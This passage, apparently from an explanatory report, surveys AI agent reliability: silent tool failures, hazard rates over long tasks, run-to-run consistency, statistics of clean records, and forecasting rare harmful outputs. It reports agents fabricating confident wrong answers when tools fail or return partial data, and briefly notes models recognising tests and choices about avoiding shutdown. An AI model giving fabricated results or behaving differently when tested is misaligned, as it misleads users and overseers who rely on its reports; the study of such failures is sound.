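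The same problem has occurred in experiments on systems other than Wu's. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with files, databases and web services, and made a tool fail in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of the runs ended with a confident wrong answer. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused access, 15% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, but when it returned only part of the data, 38% did. For example, one agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

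Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not when the data was incomplete. An agent that has not noticed missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction. Real services can create this situation. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research services and found that 11 gave a normal-looking answer to at least one plausible mistake in a request, for instance by ignoring a misspelled filter. If a database that has worked for months starts to leave out rows, an agent's daily report may look the same as the day before.

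### What automatic checks and a human reader found

Wu's eight weeks of records cover 22 incidents. Besides ordinary software tests, the system had 827 automatic "governance checks", which compared its code and settings with written rules. For 15 of the incidents, Wu assessed whether the checks already in place could have prevented the failure. They could not have fully prevented any, though they might have given a partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would largely block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again.

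In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks had missed the failure because nobody had thought of that kind of problem, so more checks of the familiar kinds would not have helped. Sixty-seven checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success. The longest silent failure, a backup that did not work for 60 days, lasted partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools. They returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal.

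A person discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading, but this is a rough figure from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI coding assistant built the system, investigated its failures and classified them, with no independent check on their judgement. The study also covers only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so the longest ones may be missing. The 70% figure should not be expected to hold elsewhere, but the study shows that a person who uses the output every day can notice problems that a large set of automatic tests misses. Wu knew what had happened the day before and what a useful digest looked like, information that was not built into any of the tests.

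Wu (2026) then tried to automate this kind of reading in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. A program looked for five warning signs taken from past incidents and passed suspicious texts to a language model. In offline tests, the warning signs alone caught all six examples of known problems but none of four new kinds. The program itself also failed silently ten times. In one case, it read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and reported that the document was cut off.

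Neither a program nor a person can find every failure by reading messages, because 16 of the 24 incidents in the later study left no trace in any text the user received. In one case, two of the assistant's jobs used the wrong options for about five months when saving material to its knowledge base. The saving program discarded the material, stored a note containing only the name of an option, and reported success. This happened 327 times, and the notes went into the nightly analyses that Wu received. Wu discovered the notes by accident, when a count for an unrelated question came out as zero.

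## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run

An agent that has worked well for a month could be less likely to fail than a new one, more likely, or equally likely. The failures described so far include examples of each: a bad sleep interval shows up within days, a memory leak brings a program closer to failing every hour, and a server can misroute a request on any day. An owner can reasonably check an agent less often as its record grows if the hazard rate usually falls, but should check it more often if the rate usually rises.

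### Half-lives

A *survival curve*, written $S(t)$, gives the chance of reaching time $t$ without a failure. The simplest one has a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted this curve to data from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. METR summarises each agent by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. If the hazard rate is constant, this horizon is a half-life $h$, and

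$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The longest task that an agent completes with probability $p$ is then $h \log_2(1/p)$. High success rates reduce it drastically:

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 2.3 minutes |

These hours measure how long the work would take a human, and the agent may need more or less time. If an agent with a constant hazard has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work without a failure, then even after a perfect Monday it has a 50% chance of doing the same on Tuesday, so its chance of getting through both days is 25%.

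Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means the whole task fails. His half-life curve, which assumes a constant risk of failure, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

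People did better on long tasks than they would have if their hazard rate were constant. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard rate, that implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord also suggested that the difference may arise because the graph combined people of different abilities.

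### Fits with a falling hazard

The *Weibull curve* is a common way to let the hazard change over time. It adds a shape parameter $k$ to a time scale $s$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The hazard rate is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, so it stays constant if $k = 1$, rises if $k$ is larger and falls if $k$ is smaller. When another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, every AI model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a $k$ of about 0.37. At 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the length of the task doubles.

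These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. Newer models had a lower hazard at every task length, but $k$ had hardly changed over the years.

If two agents have the same half-life, one with a falling hazard does better on long tasks than one with a constant hazard, but worse on short tasks, because more of its failures come early. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a $k$ of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes for a constant hazard. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord therefore called these horizons "deeply uncertain". The curves agree where there is plenty of data but diverge at the high success rates that matter for rare failures.

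### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

METR's data show how often an agent completes whole tasks of different lengths, not when during a task it fails. Some tasks are harder than others that take a person just as long, and these differences in difficulty alone can make the hazard seem to fall.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 an hour, and the other half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.1 an hour. The agent fails sooner on the hard tasks, so easy tasks make up a growing share of those still running.

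| Hours | Tasks still running | Share of those that are hard | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.055 |
| 5 | 78% | 39% | 0.045 |
| 10 | 64% | 29% | 0.036 |
| 20 | 48% | 14% | 0.023 |
| 40 | 34% | 3% | 0.012 |

The average hazard falls by more than half in the first 20 hours, although each task's hazard stays constant. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to these results would find a $k$ below 1 and might wrongly conclude that the agent gets safer as it works.

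The average is still useful to an owner who does not know whether a task is easy or hard. After 20 hours without a failure, the task is probably easy, and 0.023 is the right estimate of the risk of failure in the next hour. But the estimate cannot fall below 0.01, however long the record gets. If the owner then gives the agent a new task from the same mix, the estimate goes back to 0.055, because the record was evidence about the old task and the agent had not become more reliable.

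Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how serious it is. Any Weibull curve with a $k$ below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks whose hazards all rise. If the fitted value is 0.6, we can conclude only that the true value within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted $k$ was 0.53, lower than the typical value for AI agents. More data of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity, because it remains even when the curve is measured perfectly.

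METR's tasks do vary a great deal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at cases in which a model tried the same task several times. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of these cases. In fact, this happened in 83% of them. They also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take people 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI models, so human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range.

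### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once shows how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of success on every run of every task, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, two runs both succeed 50% of the time. A single run of each task cannot distinguish these cases, because the expected success rate is 50% in both.

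Zhao uses this information to estimate the shape of the hazard within tasks. Let each task have its own difficulty $Z$, so that the chance of completing it is $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this:

$$\left(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}.$$

Succeeding twice at a task is therefore as likely as succeeding once at a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. For two one-hour tasks, the equivalent single task is two hours long if the hazard is constant ($k = 1$), four hours if it falls with $k = 0.5$, and about 1.4 hours if it rises with $k = 2$. An analyst can work out $k$ by comparing the two success rates in real data.

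Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data. In more than 600 combinations of model and method, no result clearly showed a falling hazard. For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many results showed a rising one. In the main analysis, $k$ was clearly above 1 for all five of these models in the older release and nine of the ten in the newer one. But the evidence is fragile. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed completing, and left out those with estimated lengths, $k$ was clearly above 1 for three of the five models in the older release and none of the ten in the newer one.

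The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. It cannot be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length. If long tasks are harder from the first step, perhaps because their instructions are longer, the success rate will drop steeply with length even if the hazard never rises during a task.

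### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption in four experiments, with the analysis plans fixed in advance. Each problem gave a model a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by the next entry in the first list, add the matching entry in the second, and report the result. A 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so if the assumption held, a model's accuracy on the shared steps would be the same in both.

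The share of runs that got the early steps right was lower in the longer version every time. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, and 573 of 800 did when it had 48.

| Experiment | Model | Steps in each version | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points, with different settings |
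| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Another model family | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. They added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. In one test, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

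The experiments also provide evidence of a rising hazard that doesn't depend on the prefix assumption, because it comes from following single runs. If the hazard had not risen, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was below that square by about 50 percentage points on average, so errors came faster in the second half for at least some of the problems.

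When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate fell back to that of a short problem. An owner could similarly divide a long job into short runs, but a person or program would have to check each intermediate result before the next run used it.

Both models are small, and the problems involve arithmetic without tools, so the effects may not be the same size in a modern agent at work. The results still show that the prefix assumption can fail in a way that would make the hazard appear to rise in METR's data when it does not. Those data therefore do not establish whether agents become safer or more dangerous during a task.

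### Following agents step by step

A more direct approach is to record the step at which each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) did this with a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent had to say whether it would wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating it ended the run and counted as a failure.

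The data cover 84,540 runs with eight models. The agent failed, by eating the marshmallow, in about one run in six. The failure rate was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% at each later step. These figures combine different models and instructions, so the drop may not mean that the risk fell sharply during each run. Some agents were told to play a child, which raised the odds of failure at each step almost ninefold compared with playing an adult, and some were told to crave marshmallows. Runs with such instructions tended to fail early, so fewer of them remained at later steps, as with the hard tasks in the example above.

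The pattern varied by model. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, one early and one late. A mixture of constant hazards can only produce a falling average, so the late peak means that the hazard must have risen in at least some runs of these two models.

The models also gave different reasons for early and late failures. Early failures often came with talk of temptation, while about a fifth of the late ones came with talk of boredom or exhaustion. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably repeating how people write about waiting. The study used older models in an artificial game, and the agents knew which step they had reached, so its main value for other agents is its method. The eight models produced several different hazard curves in the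 same game, so it isn't safe to assume that one curve fits all models.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that more capable models were more accurate but only a little more consistent from one run to the next. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each model five times on every task. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

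The way consistency is measured may explain part of this. If a model completes a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2p - 1)^2$. Five successes in five attempts score 1 and four successes score 0.36, but five failures also score 1. A weak model can therefore score highly by failing every time. As it improves, it will start to complete some of those tasks occasionally, and its consistency will fall even though it has become more useful.

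Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that difficulty matters in a similar way in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked models each question at least 30 times and measured how much of the error came from *variance* (different answers on different attempts) and how much from *bias* (the same mistake each time). Among Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or grew with model size, although that trend was noisy.

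The share of variance also grew with the length of the work, both on questions that needed more reasoning and on coding tasks that needed more actions. Even within a single task, attempts with more actions than usual had less consistent errors than shorter attempts, with about the same average score. A long run is therefore more likely to fail in a way that the owner has not seen before and cannot easily reproduce.

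Measurements from the second half of 2026 show large differences between current models. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks, compares the share of tasks a model passes in a single run with the share it passes in all eight runs.

| Model | Passed in one run | Passed in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
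| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

The best model in this table also passes all eight runs most often, but equally accurate models can differ in consistency. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 pass equally often in a single run, yet GLM-5.2 has a group of tasks it passes every time and Kimi K3 has almost none. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found a smaller difference of the same kind. Two models each completed about 59% of their attempts, but one completed 51% of the tasks in all three runs and the other 43%.

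The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 also show how well past success on a task predicts success on the same task. After passing a task once, the model passes the next attempt about 87% of the time, and after passing it seven times, about 98% of the time. The rate is higher after seven passes because the task is then probably one the model can do reliably, not because the model has learned between runs. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, gives a similar figure for a single success. Its two leading agents solved a problem on the second attempt in 85% of cases if they had solved it on the first, and in 30% if they had not.

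On some tasks, agents' results already vary little from run to run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), where agents operate a computer, Astra completed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six in none, so only two tasks had mixed results. Results varied much more in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), where a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

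Many of these failures do not come from a lack of ability. When an agent failed a task because it left out steps of a procedure, *AeroCopilotBench* checked whether the same model had carried out those steps in its other two attempts. For ten of the twelve models, it had done so in more than half of the cases, and for one model in 89%. Even after an owner has watched an agent perform a step correctly, the agent may leave it out next time.

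## What a record without failures can show

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 tasks with no failures found, and its owner is about to give it a million more. The clean record limits how often the agent can be failing, but it is still consistent with more failures than many people would expect.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent fails a task. Assume for now that $p$ is the same for every task and that the result of one task has no influence on the next. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long run of successes is very unlikely. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

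$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*. After $n$ successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in the next million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
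| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The owner in the example should therefore be prepared for as many as 300 failures. The agent may well do better, since 300 is the upper limit consistent with the record, not a forecast. But if 20 owners each had an agent that failed on average three tasks in 10,000, about one of them would still see a clean record of this length.

### The chance of another clean stretch

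The rule of three does not give the probability that the next 10,000 tasks will also go well. That calculation needs a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

A small thought experiment gives the answer without calculus. Pick $p$ as a random number between 0 and 1. For each task, pick another random number, and count the task as a failure if its number is below $p$. All $n$ tasks succeed exactly when $p$ is the smallest of the $n+1$ numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is $1/(n+1)$. Likewise, the chance that $n+m$ tasks all succeed is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability that $m$ more tasks succeed after $n$ have done so:

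$$P(\text{next } m \text{ succeed}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If $m = n$, this is just over one half. After 10,000 clean tasks, the next task will almost certainly succeed, but the chance that the next 10,000 all succeed is only about even. The chance that the next million all succeed is about 1%, and the expected number of failures among them is about 100.

After a long record without failures, the prediction depends mainly on how much weight the prior gives to very low failure rates. The uniform prior may seem unfair because it gives a 50% chance that the agent fails most of its tasks, but this has little effect on the prediction, since the record rules out such high failure rates.

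### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below those in the table. Aviation rules, for example, require critical equipment on airliners to cause less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much testing it would take to establish such a rate. They counted hours instead of tasks and assumed a constant hazard rate. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing would give it a $t_0/(t_0+t)$ chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, which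 would take one system about 114,000 years.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it supplies nearly all of the confidence. Suppose an engineer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, and has time to test it for 1,000. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a test without failures raises the median time to failure by the length of the test. So before the test, the engineer must already have believed the median was 999,000 hours.

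Repairing faults does not solve the problem either, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A system with 5,000 such faults would still fail about once a year, usually for a reason nobody had seen before.

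In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA that same year. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 1.1 million years before failing, and even 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

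They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so testing it takes as long as running it. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. The digest agent also fits this exception, since it produces one digest a day and a simulator can replay a month of posts in much less than a month. But a language model needs far more than a tenth of a second to write a digest, and somebody still has to judge whether each digest is good.

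Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument after two decades. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges the results could be trusted. They also explained that the strongest claim testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. It is not fixed at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000, which is a common misreading of their work.

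Few agents need aircraft-level reliability on a single task, but a large deployment can create a similar requirement. Suppose a company's agents handle a million tasks a day and it wants at most one disaster a year. By the rule of three, it would need about 1.1 billion tests without a failure to show this, equal to three years of traffic. For the same reason, it is impractical to prove a self-driving car safe by test driving alone.

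### What knowledge of the design adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they assess it. They may have proved parts of the code correct, inspected the rest, or used a similar design for years. Turning this knowledge into a full prior is hard because it means assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now known as *conservative Bayesian inference*, that requires much less. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the worst prediction.

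Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, needed only one number from the assessor, the probability $P$ that the software has no relevant faults and will therefore never fail. If it does have faults, let $q$ be its chance of failing each task. After $n$ clean tasks, the chance that the next $n$ are also clean is

$$\frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{2n}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

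The assessor does not know $q$ and so uses the value that makes this chance smallest. A $q$ near 1 is not the worst case, because a system that bad would already have failed. A $q$ near 0 is not the worst case either, because such a system would probably survive the next $n$ tasks too. The minimum lies in between, and it equals

$$\frac{2\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}.$$

| Prior chance of no faults | Guaranteed chance that an equally long stretch is clean |
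|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

With $P$ at 50% and 10,000 clean tasks, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 11,000 tasks, rarely enough to have passed the test but often enough to fail soon. The guaranteed probability of no failures falls over longer periods, but never below $P$. For the next million tasks it is about 52%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior.

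This is a large improvement, but only if the assessor can justify $P$. A 50% chance of having no faults may be reasonable for a small program that engineers can check line by line, such as a nuclear plant's shutdown program or a check in the harness that blocks every command to delete a database. It is hard to defend for a language model, which picks words at random and rarely gives any word a probability of exactly zero.

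A more recent version of the method, presented in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), lets the assessor assign probabilities to ranges of failure rates instead of requiring a belief in perfection. If an assessor is 80% sure that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, and has no view on how high the failure rate might be otherwise, the chance of 10,000 tasks without failure is at least 72% before any tests. After 10,000 tasks without failure, the chance of 10,000 more is at least 85%. The tests raised this lower bound by 13 points, and the rest came from the assessor's initial belief. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore weakens the 1993 argument but does not refute it, because strong claims still need strong evidence from outside the tests.

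### When a clean record is weaker than it looks

The calculations so far assume that tasks are independent, that neither the agent nor its work changes, and that somebody notices every failure. These assumptions often don't hold for agents, and the hazard may also change during a run.

**Failures that come in groups.** Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model with two parameters. One is the overall share $x$ of tasks that fail, and the other is the chance $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is

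$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

In each row of the next table, the agent fails one task in 1,000. That is more than three times the upper bound from the rule of three after 10,000 tasks without a failure.

| Chance that a failure is followed by another | Average number of failures in a row | Chance of 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent tasks) | 1 | 0.005% |
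| 90% | 10 | 37% |
| 99% | 100 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% |

If an agent's failures persist for long periods, a clean record of 10,000 tasks is likely even when the agent's failure rate is much higher than the rule of three suggests. Counting runs instead of tasks is safer. If the agent did 10,000 tasks in 100 runs, and failures tend to spoil a whole run, the record is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of bad runs.

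Salako and Zhao also found that additional clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. Their cautious assessors allowed a 5% chance that failures came in groups. As clean tests accumulated, the guaranteed confidence that the system met a target of one failure in 10,000 rose and then fell towards zero. This happens because a mediocre system, like an excellent one, would produce a very long clean record if the tests were too easy or the checker missed failures, and the worst-case prior gives more and more weight to the mediocre system.

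Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor believes the system may be perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a nuclear protection system has no faults. Tests without failures then never reduce the assessor's confidence, but they cannot raise it to certainty. With the same 5% doubt about grouped failures, the guaranteed confidence stops rising at about 93%.

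**New versions.** A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, apparently the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. The old version's record cannot replace this test, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround in August 2025.

Even an owner who is certain that the new version is at least as good as the old one cannot assume that beliefs about the old version are a cautious prior for the new one. Suppose the old version was equally likely to have no faults or to fail one task in ten. If the owner applies these odds to the new version and sees 100 clean tasks, they will be almost certain that it has no faults, because a version that fails one task in ten would very likely have failed by then. But the update may have lowered the failure rate to one in 10,000, and a failure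 that rare would hardly ever occur in 100 tasks.

A program may be reliable for one user and unreliable for another who gives it different inputs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of an autonomous vehicle's record remains useful when its driving conditions change. In its example, 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions gave 84% confidence that the vehicle was reliable enough. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raised this only to 90%, even though the new conditions contained fewer difficult situations. More evidence from the old conditions would have added little.

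If a checker catches only a share $d$ of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ apparently clean tasks becomes $3/(dn)$, which an owner can calculate only if they know $d$. For an agent with 10,000 apparently clean tasks and a checker that catches 30% of failures, the bound is 0.1%, or at most 1,000 failures per million tasks.

Recording failures without enough detail can also be misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

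Clean test results also count for less if the model recognised the tests as tests.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A clean test result leaves out useful information. A model that gave a safe answer may have had a one-in-ten chance of giving a dangerous one, or a one-in-a-million chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these chances and used them to predict failures that had not yet occurred. The method has five steps:

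1. Collect a few hundred test queries that resemble the ones the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This may mean sampling many answers to the same query, or calculating the probability of one particular answer from the model's own word probabilities.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the small values.
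4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through these points.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this plot.

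For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest query has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the model answered each query once, the test would almost certainly produce no dangerous answers. If these probabilities are written as 1 in 10^n, n falls from 6 to 4 as the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000. On the fitted line, n shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The riskiest query would then have about a 1-in-460 chance of producing a dangerous answer among 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 among 100,000, and 1 in 15 among a million.

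| Number of queries | Chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked models, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

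| Quantity | Average error, fitted tail | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the behaviour for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer overall (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting the tail was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The largest errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Fitting the tail underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This difference is important because an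 underestimate may lead a company to release an unsafe model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a rough substitute for a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query 100 to 500 times, and the average error was only 0.17. The method also worked well on multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 0.19 when no test case had yet made the bad choice more likely than the good one.

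The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions. The experiments also drew test queries and later queries from the same source, so they do not show how well the method works for new uses or against attackers who change their approach.

An owner could apply this method to an agent by repeating each task many times, but would have to decide in advance which failure to look for. Before Wu's assistant lost its replies for 13 hours, nobody had a reason to measure how often it would call a file HEARTBEAT.md.

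### Outputs too rare to sample

Step 2 of the forecast requires very many samples when a behaviour is very rare. After $n$ samples, a behaviour with a probability far below $1/n$ has almost certainly not appeared, so the result is zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) calls the task of telling such cases apart *low probability estimation*. It studies a simple version of the task, which is to estimate how often a model will rank one particular token as the most likely next one, given random inputs of a certain kind.

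*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the target token, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than random sampling would. Another approach uses the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each input's numbers into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

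In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested both approaches on three small models with one, two and four layers. They used target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The benchmark's creators had established the true values by running each model on about four billion random inputs. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

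Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that reaches a rare event in stages. If one case in ten passes each stage, one in a million passes all six, and passing any single stage is common enough to measure. The method discards the cases furthest from producing the target token, copies the others with small random changes, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method, but its errors varied more from one token to another.

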